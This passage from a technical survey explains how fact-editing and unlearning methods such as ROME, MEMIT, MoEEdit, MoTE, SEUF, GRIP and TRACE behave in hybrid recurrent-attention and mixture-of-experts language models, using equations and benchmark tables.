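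A hybrid stores information about a prompt in both attention's cache, which holds vectors for every earlier token, and the recurrent state. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a test called split-prefill. The model reads a context, such as a small dictionary. The experimenters then discard either the cache or the state, and the model processes a question with all its layers running normally. Scores are percentages.

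| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both kept | Cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-3B: both kept | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a dictionary entry | 100 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| Name the item at a position in a list | 100 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Answer in the requested language | 97 | 1 | 70 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Keep up a persona | 69 | 14 | 49 | 71 | 6 | 28 |

Exact retrieval remained at 64 to 98 per cent with only the attention cache but failed with only the recurrent state, even for short lists. Language and persona showed the opposite pattern. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B could usually name the language it had been told to use, but it gave the name in English.

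The state does keep some of the content. After a list of words such as "bed" and "pillow", Qwen3.5-4B with only its state wrongly confirmed in 87 per cent of cases that an absent but related word, such as "sleep", had been on the list. It made the same mistake with unrelated words in 10 per cent of cases.

Discarding half of a model's memory creates a condition absent from its training, and Afendulev and colleagues accept that this could cause part of the loss. Their state-swap test avoids the problem by using two intact contexts, each with a different dictionary and language instruction. The model answers one question with the cache from one context and the state from the other. In both models, at least 99 per cent of answers used the dictionary value from the context that supplied the cache and the language from the context that supplied the state. This division is less clear in larger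 Falcon models. At 7 and 34 billion parameters, the cache preserved persona slightly better than the state did, and in the swap test the 34-billion-parameter model got both properties right only about 71 per cent of the time.

Afendulev and colleagues describe a software fault that could affect attempts to repeat this work. Many public implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state when the question is entered all at once, so the state appears to contain no information. The researchers checked each model for this fault. The language results also rule it out as the cause of the zeros, since a state that never reached the model couldn't have set the language.

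The prompt contained all of these facts, so the model did not have to recall any from its weights. A hybrid can complete "The Space Needle is in" starting from an empty cache and state, because the subject is in the question and the layers that process it hold the knowledge. The zeros are therefore not evidence that recurrent layers, or the MLPs beside them, store no facts. ROME edits facts in pure Mamba, which has no attention cache.

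A small change would make split-prefill useful for editing. One could edit the Space Needle's location, mention the landmark in the context, and use "Which city is it in?" as the question. Discarding the cache or the state would then show which one carried the edited fact.

### Recurrent layers in retrieval

A more common way to study hybrids is to switch off a component and see what the model loses. *Functional component ablation reveals specialization patterns in hybrid language model architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) does this. Afendulev and colleagues object that standard long-context benchmarks require both exact retrieval and instruction following, so one can't tell from a lower score which of the two the component served.

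Removing layers can also hide their importance, because later layers may compensate. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) reports an example in Qwen3.5-9B, which was given a dictionary of eight entries and a question about one of them. Retrieval began abruptly at one attention layer, layer 19. Setting the output of the three recurrent layers just before it to zero cut the share of layer 19's attention on the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100 per cent because later attention layers recovered the answer. When Zeng and colleagues instead replaced the three layers' output at the last token with their output from a prompt about a different entry, the model gave the other prompt's answer in 99 per cent of cases. No other group of recurrent layers had this effect.

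The recurrent layers therefore determined what attention looked up. This is consistent with the split-prefill result, because that test discards only the state left over from the context, and the recurrent layers still process the question.

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, found a similar division of labour in two-step questions. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model has to identify Alice before it can locate the ball. They copied the vector at the last token from one story into another in which Alice was somewhere else, and checked which place the model then favoured. Recurrent layers carried the name forward, and an attention layer converted it into a place. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95 per cent of that conversion, although only four of the model's 28 attention and recurrent layers are attention layers.

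Recurrent layers sometimes did the lookup as well. Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the state of the recurrent layers that come after the last attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this multiplied the odds of the new fact by 1.3 to 2.7. Neither architecture nor training explained which models did this. It would therefore be too strong to conclude from the zeros in the split-prefill test that recurrent memory never contributes to the lookup. That test counted only exact answers, and a shift in odds of this size may not change the top answer.

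### Carrying an edited fact to the answer

Attention carries an edited fact from the subject to the end of the prompt in a transformer, and the recurrence does so in Mamba. A hybrid could use either or both. The prompt experiments don't show which it uses for an edited fact, because a stored fact and a dictionary entry may take different routes through the model.

The placement of attention layers in a hybrid model may limit which layers can be edited successfully. In Nemotron-H, the last attention layer is layer 40 of 52. An edit made at the subject's token after layer 40 can reach later tokens only through recurrent layers. If the model relies on attention to carry facts from the subject to later tokens, edits should begin to fail there, as they did after layer 43 in Mamba. Editing each layer in turn would test this. If edits still worked after layer 40, the recurrent layers must be able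 to carry them.

Questions that take several steps are more demanding. Suppose an edit places the Space Needle in Paris, the prompt states that Anna lives in Paris, and the question asks who lives in the city with the Space Needle. "Paris" has to reach the last token before an attention layer that can use it to look up Anna. A transformer has many attention layers, while some hybrids have only four. An edit in a hybrid could therefore score well on efficacy but fail on these questions because the new fact reaches the last token too late for an attention layer to use it.

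There is little evidence on the depth at which hybrids recall stored facts. When Zeng and colleagues cut Qwen3.5-9B down to its first 24 of 32 layers, it kept 94 per cent of its ability to retrieve information from the prompt but only 47 per cent of its score on six knowledge-focused benchmarks, measured relative to chance. The knowledge score rose gradually with depth instead of jumping at an attention layer. This hints that recalling stored knowledge depends on more of the network than prompt retrieval does. However, those benchmarks also test reasoning, and the output layer may be unable to decode an intermediate vector. Causal tracing on a hybrid would provide better evidence.

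### Spreading an edit over unlike layers

The simplest way to use MEMIT in a hybrid model is to edit only the MLPs and leave the attention and recurrent projections unchanged. The edited matrices are then all of the same kind, even if the layers next to them differ.

If MEMIT edited the recurrent projections as well as the MLPs, it could achieve a different fraction of the planned change in each. That fraction, $\rho/(1+\rho)$, depends on the key. The keys of an MLP and of a Gated DeltaNet layer come from different computations, so their typical $\rho$ could differ widely.

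Suppose two layers must together add 2 units to the stream, and that $\rho$ is 4 for the MLP, which then makes 0.8 of the change assigned to it, and 0.25 for the recurrent projection, which makes 0.2. MEMIT assigns half of the total to the earlier layer and whatever is still missing to the later one. If the MLP comes first, it adds 0.8, the recurrent layer adds 0.24 of the missing 1.2, and the total is 1.04. In the opposite order, the recurrent layer adds 0.2, the MLP adds 1.44 of the missing 1.8, and the total is 1.64. The numbers are invented, but they show that the order of the layers could affect a result regardless of where the fact is stored. Setting the protection separately for each kind of matrix would reduce the problem.

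Sequential and parallel hybrids may also respond differently to edits. In the models that Lee and colleagues trained, attention and Mamba layers produced similar output vectors when one fed the other, but much less similar ones when they ran side by side, particularly in the early and middle layers. In a parallel model, a change that is typical of attention's output could therefore be unusual for the SSM's. Some parallel designs also average the two outputs, which would halve the change produced by editing only one component.

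The first recurrent layers are best left out of any such edit. Zeng and colleagues found that zeroing the first three in Qwen3.5-9B raised its perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 1,059. These layers seem to preserve the identity of each token, which the later layers depend on.

### One block at several depths

Zamba's shared block breaks assumption 4, since a token's vector passes through the same weights several times. Let $k_1, \dots, k_n$ be the keys for one token at the $n$ depths where the block runs, and let $r$ be the change that the edit should make at the first of them. With $d = C^{-1}k_1$, the rank-one edit changes the output at depth $j$ by

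$$r\,\frac{d^{T}k_j}{d^{T}k_1}.$$

If the ratio is 0.6 at one other depth and zero elsewhere, the block makes 1.6 times the intended change in total, not counting the effect of the earlier change on the later key. If the keys are distinct enough, an editor could gather them from all the depths and solve for a change that produces $r$ at one depth and nothing at the others. The covariance $C$ would also have to include keys from every depth. Editing a Mamba layer's own $W_o$ avoids these complications.

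Reuse could also be an advantage if a model that returns to an edited weight can use the new fact in a later step of reasoning. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) tested this on small models trained on an invented network of facts. One was an ordinary 12-layer transformer, and another ran the same three layers four times. Two more models combined these designs with a shared memory, a set of small expert networks consulted three times in each pass. Niu changed single facts with a ROME-style edit. If the edit worked, the model then had to answer a two-step question that depended on the changed fact, which it had answered correctly before the edit.

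| Model | Two-step answers that followed the edit, mean of five runs (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 1.4 | 0.0–3.3 |
| Looped transformer | 12.9 | 3.9–29.7 |
| Ordinary transformer with memory | 81.0 | 71.3–95.5 |
| Looped transformer with memory | 86.3 | 77.8–91.9 |

Looping alone helped little, and most of the improvement came from the memory. In the looped model with memory, Niu traced each fact to one expert, which the model used both for direct questions and for the later step of two-step questions. Editing a fact hardly changed unrelated facts, but it also changed between 5 and 50 per cent of the facts that shared its expert.

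A weakness of the comparison, which Niu discusses, is that the edits changed rows of the memory in two models and columns of an MLP's output projection in the others. Direct edits always succeeded in the models without memory, so failed edits don't explain the gap. The ordinary transformer may have learned the two-step answers as separate facts, which an edit to one step would not change.

Zamba looks more like the ordinary transformer with memory than like the looped one, because layers with their own weights separate the uses of its shared block. But the block has a single MLP instead of 128 experts. Niu trained a model with one shared network of this kind and found that it learned to combine facts, but did not include it in the editing comparison. Edits carried over into reasoning less well with 13 experts than with 128, though still better than without a memory. An edit to Zamba's shared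 MLP might therefore carry over somewhat better than an edit to an ordinary MLP, but it might also disturb more of the other facts. This is a guess, because none of Niu's models had recurrent layers like Mamba's.

### Hybrids made from trained transformers

Some hybrids are made from trained transformers, whose weights already store facts and reflect any earlier edits and deletions. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez et al., 2026) converts a transformer such as Qwen3 by replacing some of its attention layers with recurrent ones. To choose which layers to replace, the method limits one attention layer at a time to the most recent 2,048 tokens and measures how much performance drops on tasks with long inputs. It then replaces the layers that caused the smallest drops.

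Most of the new model's weights come from the original model, including the MLPs, embeddings, norms and remaining attention layers, which are copied unchanged. Each recurrent layer starts with the query, key, value and output projections of the attention layer it replaces, while its decay and convolution parameters start from random values. The new layers are then trained to match the old ones, and finally the whole model is trained to predict text. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes fewer than 150 billion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3's original training.

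Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, use a smaller training budget. They keep attention in the layers where restoring it brings the hybrid's predictions closest to the original model's. An alignment stage of 100 million tokens leaves the MLPs frozen. Another stage of 600 million tokens trains all the weights to match the original's output probabilities. Performance on short commonsense questions barely changed with the number of attention layers kept, even when only one remained. This result is compatible with much of the stored knowledge surviving in the copied weights.

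Neither study set out to test whether an earlier edit or deletion survives the conversion. A ROME edit lies in an MLP, so the copy contains it exactly. But the edit works only if the subject still produces nearly the same key, which it might not, because the layers before the MLP have changed. In the toy example from the first section, the edit adds 2 to the first output for the key $(1, 1)$. If conversion shifts the key to $(0.8, 1)$, the edit adds 1.92, and if it shifts the key to $(1, 0.8)$, the edit adds only 1.68. A short alignment on ordinary text may also be least accurate in the rarely used directions that an edit depends on most.

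The last stage of training probably matters more. In Li and colleagues' method, the original model is the teacher. If it already has the edit, its output probabilities favour the new fact whenever the subject comes up, so training should help preserve the edit. Priming ends by training the model to predict real text, and any text that states the old fact would push the model back towards it. The same risk is greater for deletions, since fine-tuning has restored erased concepts in image models.

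Testing whether edits and unlearning survive conversion would need few new tools. One could edit 1,000 facts in a transformer, convert it by both methods, and measure efficacy and specificity before conversion and after each stage. For unlearning, one could convert an unlearned TOFU model and its reference model in the same way, then compare the two. If the forgotten answers returned only in the unlearned model, conversion would have undone the unlearning.

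## Models in which a router chooses the weights

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same matrices, so an editor knows in advance which weights will process a subject. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This lets developers add parameters without adding much computation. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which most of the experiments below use, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Many recent transformers have such layers, and so do hybrids such as Jamba.

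### Scores, selection and a weighted sum

Let $u$ be a token's vector as it enters the layer. The router holds one vector $e_n$ for each expert and computes the scores $s_n = u^{T}e_n$. It keeps the few experts with the highest scores (8 of 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B), a step known as top-k selection. If $S$ is the set of selected experts, their weights are

$$g_n = \frac{\exp(s_n)}{\sum_{j \in S}\exp(s_j)},$$

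and every other expert has weight zero. Each selected expert computes its own key $k_n$ from $u$ and multiplies it by its own output projection $W_n$. The layer then adds $\sum_n g_n W_n k_n$ to the residual stream.

The layer has 128 key-value matrices instead of one, and it combines a different small set of them for each token. If the routing stayed fixed, one could still treat the layer as a single linear store by placing all the matrices side by side and stacking the weighted keys $g_n k_n$ into one long key that is mostly zeros.

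An edit can change the routing even when it leaves the router's own weights unchanged. Suppose a layer selects one expert per token, and the scores are 1.0 for expert A and 0.9 for expert B. An edit in an earlier layer changes $u$ slightly and raises B's score to 1.1. The token now goes to B, and the layer applies a different matrix. If an editor had written a fact into A, the model no longer uses it for this token. This is a routing shift, and it violates assumption 6, that the path through the network stays the same after the change.

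The effect is smaller when the layer selects several experts. If the layer also has an expert C with a score of 2.0 and selects two experts, C has a weight of 0.73 and A has 0.27 before the edit. Afterwards, C has 0.71 and B has 0.29. The edit replaces only the selected expert with the smallest weight, because its score is nearest the cut-off.

### Editing all the experts together

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, adapted AlphaEdit to these layers. Their method obtains the target outputs $v_i$ by gradient search, as ROME and MEMIT do, and then looks for a change $D_n$ to each expert's output projection that minimises

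$$\sum_{i \in E}\Big\lVert \sum_n g_{i,n}(W_n + D_n)k_{i,n} - v_i \Big\rVert^2 + \sum_{i \in P}\Big\lVert \sum_n g_{i,n}D_n k_{i,n} \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_n \lVert D_n\rVert^2.$$

$E$ is the set of facts to edit and $P$ the set of prompts to preserve. The first term fits the combined output to the target, the second preserves the original outputs on $P$, and the third keeps the changes small.

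Because of the sum inside the first term, the best change to each expert depends on the changes to the others. Suppose a token uses two experts with weights 0.6 and 0.4 and keys of unit length, and the layer's output must rise by 1. If only the first expert changes, its output must rise by 1/0.6, or 1.67. The smallest joint change raises the first expert's output by 1.15 and the second's by 0.77, which reduces the total squared size of the change from 2.78 to 1.92. Smaller changes to the matrices should disturb other facts less.

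Gu and colleagues then replace the preservation term with AlphaEdit's null-space projection, computing a separate projection for each expert from that expert's keys. The layer's output on preserved text then barely changes, so the routers in later layers, which the projection does not alter, receive nearly the same vectors as before and select the same experts.

The projection depends on how much text reaches each expert, which may be a weakness. Gu and colleagues used 100,000 samples. If these are single tokens and each expert's statistics include only the tokens routed to it, an expert gets 6,250 on average, and a rarely chosen one may get far fewer. Many directions would then look unused only because the sample was too small.

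The remaining problem is to solve for all the experts at once. If each of 128 experts has keys with 1,000 entries, a direct solution means inverting a matrix with 128,000 rows. MoEEdit uses block coordinate descent instead: it holds every expert but one fixed, solves for that one in closed form, and moves on to the next in random order. With $\tilde{k}$ for a projected key and $r_i$ for the part of the target that the other experts don't yet supply, each step is

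$$\widehat{D}_n = \Big(\sum_{i} g_{i,n}\, r_i\, \tilde{k}_{i,n}^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i} g_{i,n}^2\, \tilde{k}_{i,n}\tilde{k}_{i,n}^{T} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1},$$

which inverts a matrix only as large as one expert's keys. The projection then turns $\widehat{D}_n$ into the actual change. In the two-expert example with $\lambda = 1$, the first pass raises the experts' outputs by 0.44 and 0.25, the second adjusts these to 0.40 and 0.26, and later passes hardly change them. The sums stay well below the target because $\lambda$ is large compared with these short keys. Since the objective is convex, the passes converge to the joint solution. The experiments used 4 passes on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 10 on GPT-OSS-20B, which selects 4 of 32 experts.

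Gu and colleagues made 1,000 edits in successive batches of 50. The table gives efficacy, generalization and specificity on CounterFact, in per cent.

| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 13.3 / 15.1 / 84.5 | 11.8 / 14.7 / 84.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 80.7 / 64.0 / 41.4 | 83.4 / 58.4 / 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 82.4 / 22.8 / 71.5 | 73.8 / 43.1 / 59.8 |
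| AdaLoRA (low-rank adapters) | 51.9 / 49.8 / 48.1 | 62.4 / 55.0 / 43.7 |
| UnKE | 89.3 / 82.9 / 48.2 | 78.0 / 44.4 / 73.9 |
| MoEEdit | 99.3 / 94.1 / 81.0 | 95.9 / 44.1 / 81.1 |

MoEEdit's result on Qwen is about as good as AlphaEdit's on dense models. On zsRE, its efficacy was 84.5 per cent on Qwen and 81.7 on GPT-OSS, while the best alternatives reached 44.2 and 46.6. But fewer than half of its edits to GPT-OSS still worked when the prompt was reworded, and ordinary fine-tuning did 14 points better on that measure. MoEEdit changed five layers of Qwen but only one of GPT-OSS, which might partly explain why the GPT-OSS edits were weaker.

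All four alternatives come from work on dense models, but they rely on gradient training. The comparison doesn't include ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, so it can't show how badly a closed-form edit designed for dense models would do if someone applied it to one expert and ignored the rest.

### How far the routing moved

To measure routing shift, Gu and colleagues compare the sets of experts selected before and after editing:

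$$\frac{|S_{\text{before}} \cap S_{\text{after}}|}{|S_{\text{before}} \cup S_{\text{after}}|}.$$

This Jaccard similarity is 1 if the sets are identical. With eight experts per token, replacing one gives 7/9, or 0.78. For unedited facts, similarity in layers 11 to 40 of Qwen was 0.87 to 0.90 after MoEEdit, so an average of about 0.5 of the eight experts had changed. After fine-tuning it was 0.25 to 0.31, so more than half of the eight had changed. After UnKE and limited fine-tuning it was 0.42 to 0.53.

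Without the projection, MoEEdit still had a routing similarity of about 0.73. The projection clearly helps, but even without it, a closed-form edit to early layers seems to disturb the routing much less than gradient training does. Similarity was almost the same on the edited facts as on the others, although the projection guarantees nothing for the edited facts.

### Solving once with a tensor

MoEEdit is slow because it works through the experts one at a time and collects new activations at every edited layer. Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*, point out that the joint solution was never as expensive as it looked. Let $\Psi$ hold the long stacked keys, one column per edit, and let $R$ hold the missing parts of the targets. A standard matrix identity gives

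$$R\,\Psi^{T}(\Psi\Psi^{T} + \lambda I)^{-1} = R\,(\Psi^{T}\Psi + \lambda I)^{-1}\Psi^{T}.$$

The inverse on the left has a row for every key entry of every expert, while the inverse on the right has a row for every edit. For a batch of 50 edits, the inverse on the right is a 50×50 matrix, regardless of the number of experts.

Their method, MoTE, also restricts the form of the change. It stacks the experts' output projections into a three-way array (expert, output entry, key entry) and uses a Tucker decomposition, which extends the idea of principal components to such arrays. This gives a few main directions along each of the three axes. The edit can only combine those directions:

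$$D_n = U_{\text{out}}\Big(\sum_a U_{e}[n,a]\, G_a\Big)U_{\text{in}}^{T}P_n.$$

The three $U$ matrices come from the model's own weights and $P_n$ is the expert's null-space projection, leaving only the small matrices $G_a$ to solve for. The reasoning is that experts trained together share much of their structure, so a useful change should follow the same pattern. MoTE solves for $G_a$ only at the last edited layer and reuses a scaled-down copy in the earlier ones.

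The table shows results for 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B. The method in the middle row solves the joint problem without the tensor restriction but uses the same single-layer shortcut.

| Method | Efficacy / generalization / specificity (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| MoEEdit | 97.9 / 86.5 / 83.5 | 477 |
| Joint solution, no tensor | 94.8 / 69.7 / 83.7 | 82 |
| MoTE | 97.0 / 82.6 / 79.6 | 77 |

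MoTE was about six times as fast as MoEEdit, but nearly all of the speedup came from inverting a small matrix and solving only once, since the version without the tensor took just five seconds longer. The tensor restriction improved generalization but reduced specificity somewhat. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, it raised efficacy from 89.3 to 94.6 per cent and lowered generalization from 40.6 to 37.6 per cent, so the assumption about shared structure may suit some models better than others. The times exclude the search for target values, which both methods need, so MoTE is less than six times as fast on a complete edit.

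In Maksimov and colleagues' tests, MoEEdit scored 86.5 per cent on generalization, compared with 94.1 per cent on the same benchmark in its original paper. They say they used a later release of the Qwen model, but their scores for the unedited model and the fine-tuning baselines match the original paper's exactly. Those scores probably come from the original paper, which makes the re-run of MoEEdit the only fair comparison for MoTE.

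MoTE also changed the routing more than MoEEdit did. On Qwen, routing similarity on untouched facts was 0.66 to 0.70 for MoTE and 0.87 to 0.90 for MoEEdit. Specificity didn't fall in proportion, and on GPT-OSS MoTE had higher specificity (81.9 against 80.9) despite its lower similarity. A moderate routing shift evidently does little harm to similar facts. It might do more harm to performance on mathematics or code, which neither group measured.

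The null-space projection seems essential to MoTE. When Maksimov and colleagues removed it, all three CounterFact scores fell to about 50 per cent (chance level) on every model they tried.

### Unlearning that changes the selection instead

Fact edits shift the routing as a side effect, but in unlearning, a routing shift can itself lower the loss. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied gradient ascent, gradient difference (gradient ascent plus an ordinary loss on the retain set), NPO and RMU to two mixture-of-experts models and two dense ones. In the WMDP tests, most of the resulting mixture-of-experts models lost far more general ability than the dense models did and forgot less of the target material.

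The router seemed the most likely cause, so they tried gradient ascent with different parts of the model frozen. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and chance is 25 on both tests.

| What gradient ascent trained | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP | MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 41.9 | 59.8 | 38.0 | 55.0 |
| Experts and routers | 29.5 | 33.9 | 24.6 | 31.5 |
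| Routers only | 25.3 | 29.8 | 23.8 | 33.2 |
| Experts only | 25.4 | 32.4 | 26.0 | 34.4 |
| One expert, with SEUF | 29.9 | 50.1 | 27.0 | 51.0 |

Freezing the routers didn't help. A router's input depends on the experts in earlier layers, so training those experts still changes which experts it selects. Zhuang and colleagues found that the overlap between the experts selected during training and those selected originally kept falling while the forget loss improved.

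They attribute the damage to a change in which experts the router chooses. On a narrow topic, 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in a layer handle most of the tokens. As unlearning proceeds, the router shifts these tokens to other experts that hold little knowledge of the topic. The forget loss falls because the model no longer uses the original experts, which still hold the knowledge. Meanwhile, training damages the newly chosen experts and the unrelated abilities they support.

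The third row of the table is the clearest evidence that a model can score low on WMDP with its experts intact, since no expert changed. But MMLU also fell nearly to chance, so the routing no longer gave access to knowledge of any kind. The result is better evidence that changing the routing can ruin a model than that it can selectively hide one topic.

SEUF runs the forget set through the model, averages the weight $g_n$ that the router gives each expert, and picks the expert with the highest average in the whole model. It trains only that expert and its router, which make up 0.06 per cent of the parameters. An extra "anchor" loss pushes the expert's weight towards 1 and the weights of the others in its layer towards 0, so that the router keeps sending the forget data to it. Adding SEUF to RMU on Qwen raised MMLU accuracy from 35.6 to 53.5 per cent, while WMDP accuracy stayed near chance.

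Training more experts lowered the MMLU score. On DeepSeek, it was 51.0 per cent with one expert, 46.5 with six in the same layer and 25.7 with six in different layers. It is odd that changing one expert in one layer would remove a topic that several experts handle in every layer. The change may block the topic, much as RMU does, and leave the knowledge stored in the other experts intact. Zhuang and colleagues recovered nothing on RWKU with optimised adversarial prompts, but such prompts still pass through the altered expert.

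### Constraining the router

*GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), by the four researchers who developed MoEEdit, takes the opposite approach to SEUF. It lets unlearning change every expert and restricts only the router. Its measure, routing stability, is the Jaccard similarity described earlier, averaged over the retain set.

A simple constraint would forbid any change in the router's scores on retained text. Zhu and colleagues found this too strict and require only that the selection stay the same. Let $\theta_j$ be the router's vector for expert $j$, $\Delta\theta_j$ its update and $x$ a vector from retained text. Then

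$$\Delta\theta_j^{T}x = 0 \ \text{ if } x \text{ selected expert } j, \qquad \Delta\theta_j^{T}x \le \tau \ \text{ otherwise},$$

where $\tau$ is the gap between expert $j$'s score and the lowest selected score. In the earlier example, A's score must stay at 1.0, and B's can fall freely or rise by less than 0.1. An update that raised it by 0.2 would break the rule.

One version of GRIP enforces this during training. It projects each router update away from the retained vectors in the current batch and then corrects any remaining violations, which makes training take 1.71 times as long. The other version runs unlearning without this constraint and repairs the router afterwards. It solves a least-squares problem to find a router that gives retained text its original scores despite the changed vectors, and takes 1.21 times as long.

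Zhu and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They trained the model with each method until it reached about the same forget accuracy, so the comparison mainly measures what the model kept. The original model scores about 70 per cent on MMLU.

| Method | WMDP (%) | MMLU (%) | Routing stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 26 | 35 | 0.43 |
| RMU, frozen router | 26 | 32 | 0.57 |
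| RMU with SEUF | 25 | 58 | 0.89 |
| RMU with GRIP, during training | 24 | 65 | 0.96 |
| RMU with GRIP, afterwards | 28 | 66 | 0.99 |

GRIP also improved on SEUF with gradient difference and NPO. On a smaller model, Qwen1.5-MoE, Zhu and colleagues report MMLU scores of 61 to 63 per cent after unlearning with GRIP. These are higher than the 59.8 per cent that Zhuang and colleagues measured before any unlearning, so the two groups' scores aren't comparable.

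The frozen router's result is the most puzzling, because a router that never changes satisfies both of GRIP's conditions, yet its stability was only 0.57. The conditions alone therefore can't explain the 0.96 that GRIP reached during training. The router must also have adapted, within those conditions, as the experts changed. The result for the version that repairs the router afterwards is easier to understand, because that version corrects directly for the changed vectors.

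Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the knowledge was still in the experts. They ran the WMDP questions through the unlearned model but made it use the experts the original model would have selected, a method they call expert forcing. This raised accuracy from 26 to 37 per cent for unconstrained unlearning, from 25 to 33 for SEUF, and from 24 to 27 for GRIP.

This supports the claim that unconstrained unlearning leaves some knowledge behind. But an attacker can recover it without interfering with the router. Giving the unconstrained model five example questions in the prompt raised its accuracy to 38 per cent, slightly more than forcing did, and rephrasing the question as a poem raised it to 37. With GRIP, the same two attacks reached 28 and 29 per cent. The experts the model selects after unlearning can evidently still supply some of the answers, so rerouting is only part of what hides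 them.

### Which routing should an unlearned model have?

The goal of unlearning is to produce the model that would have resulted from training without the forget data, whereas GRIP is designed to preserve the original model's routing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that these are different targets. The router was trained partly on the forget data, so a model trained without it would probably assign some experts differently. If an expert came to specialise in virology because of the forget set, a model trained without those texts might use the same expert for chemistry and send ordinary biology elsewhere. A stability of 1.00 would then mean that the model differs from the ideal one. Zhu and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that retraining a large model for comparison is too expensive and that preserving the routing kept the model useful. They expect the two targets to diverge most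 when the forget set is large or closely tied to the retained data.

MUSE, a benchmark in which the model has to forget news articles, provides some evidence on this. One of its scores compares how easily a membership test can tell that the articles were in the training data with how easily it can do so for a model fine-tuned only on the retained articles. The ideal score is 0. Plain RMU scored −41.3, and the two versions of GRIP scored −42.8 and −41.9. GRIP did not consistently improve the scores for the other objectives either. Zhu and colleagues report these scores for completeness and draw no conclusions from them, but this is their only measure that uses a reference model trained without the data, and GRIP came no closer to that model by this measure. They could also use the reference model to check the routing itself, by measuring how far the reference model's selections differ from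 the original model's. Fine-tuning probably changes a router less than pretraining does, so a small difference would be only mildly reassuring.

### Experts that the retain data misses

GRIP protects the selection, but an expert can also suffer damage while the selection stays the same. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, trace this to the retain set. An expert receives gradients only from tokens routed to it. If a fraction $p^f$ of forget tokens and a fraction $p^r$ of retain tokens reach an expert, then under gradient difference its gradient is

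$$-p^{f}\,\bar{g}^{f} + \lambda\, p^{r}\,\bar{g}^{r},$$

where $\bar{g}^f$ and $\bar{g}^r$ are the average gradients from those tokens and $\lambda$ is the weight of the retain loss.

Suppose an expert receives 30 per cent of forget tokens but only 2 per cent of retain tokens. With $\lambda = 1$ and average gradients of similar size, the forget loss affects this expert 15 times as strongly as the retain loss. Raising $\lambda$ to 15 would balance the two. But if another expert receives 5 per cent of forget tokens and 10 per cent of retain tokens, the retain loss would then affect it 30 times as strongly as the forget loss, so no single value of $\lambda$ suits both experts. This mismatch is common because retain sets often consist of general text, such as Wikipedia articles, that seldom reaches the experts for a specialised topic.

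Their method, TRACE, uses a standard outlier rule to select the experts with unusually high $p^f$, and freezes the rest of the model. It then gives extra weight to retain tokens that reach the selected experts, so that the weighted $p^r$ comes closer to $p^f$. In the example, those tokens would need about 15 times their normal weight, although a penalty on large weights would keep the actual figure lower. Xie and colleagues report that, at a similar level of forgetting on WMDP, TRACE kept 9 per cent more general ability in relative terms than the strongest alternative. It was also best on three of four measures on the books version of MUSE.

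TRACE suggests a different explanation for SEUF's result that one expert is better than six. The additional experts may have done harm because the retain set hardly reached them, not because there were too many. GRIP's results also support this explanation, since it trains all the experts and keeps more general ability than SEUF. The two newer methods would be worth combining, because GRIP acts on the router and TRACE on the retain loss.

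### Expert layers in hybrids

None of these experiments was designed to test a hybrid, and the unlearning experiments all used transformers. The only edited model that may be a hybrid is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer. Maksimov and colleagues, who edited it, don't describe how it mixes information between tokens. If it keeps the hybrid layout of Qwen3.5, these are the first published fact edits to a hybrid. On CounterFact, MoEEdit reached 93.4 per cent efficacy, 78.6 per cent generalization and 78.0 per cent specificity, and MoTE reached 89.2, 68.4 and 75.3 per cent. Both methods did worse than on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the larger number of experts could explain this just as well as a different layout.

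Most of the mathematics should still apply when a recurrence, rather than attention, produces the vectors that enter the expert layer. The joint objective, the per-expert projection, GRIP's constraint and TRACE's weights depend only on those vectors and on the router's scores. For the same reason, freezing the routers of a hybrid is unlikely to stop a routing shift.

MoTE's shortcut, which reuses one layer's solution in the layers before it, is less certain to work because it assumes that neighbouring expert layers respond similarly to a change. In a hybrid, one of those layers may follow attention and the next may follow a recurrence. Solving separately at each layer would avoid the assumption but lose some of the speedup.

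An edit can also disturb the routing through recurrence. The decay in a Mamba layer depends on the current token, so an edit that changes the subject's vector before such a layer could alter what the layer retains of unrelated text, which could change the router's inputs for many later tokens. Tests of these methods on a hybrid should measure routing similarity at increasing distances after the edited subject, and collect the preserved keys from long documents as well as short prompts. In Jamba, an editor could avoid changing the experts by editing the plain MLPs in layers that have no experts, but would still need to check the routers in later layers.

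## Masked diffusion language models

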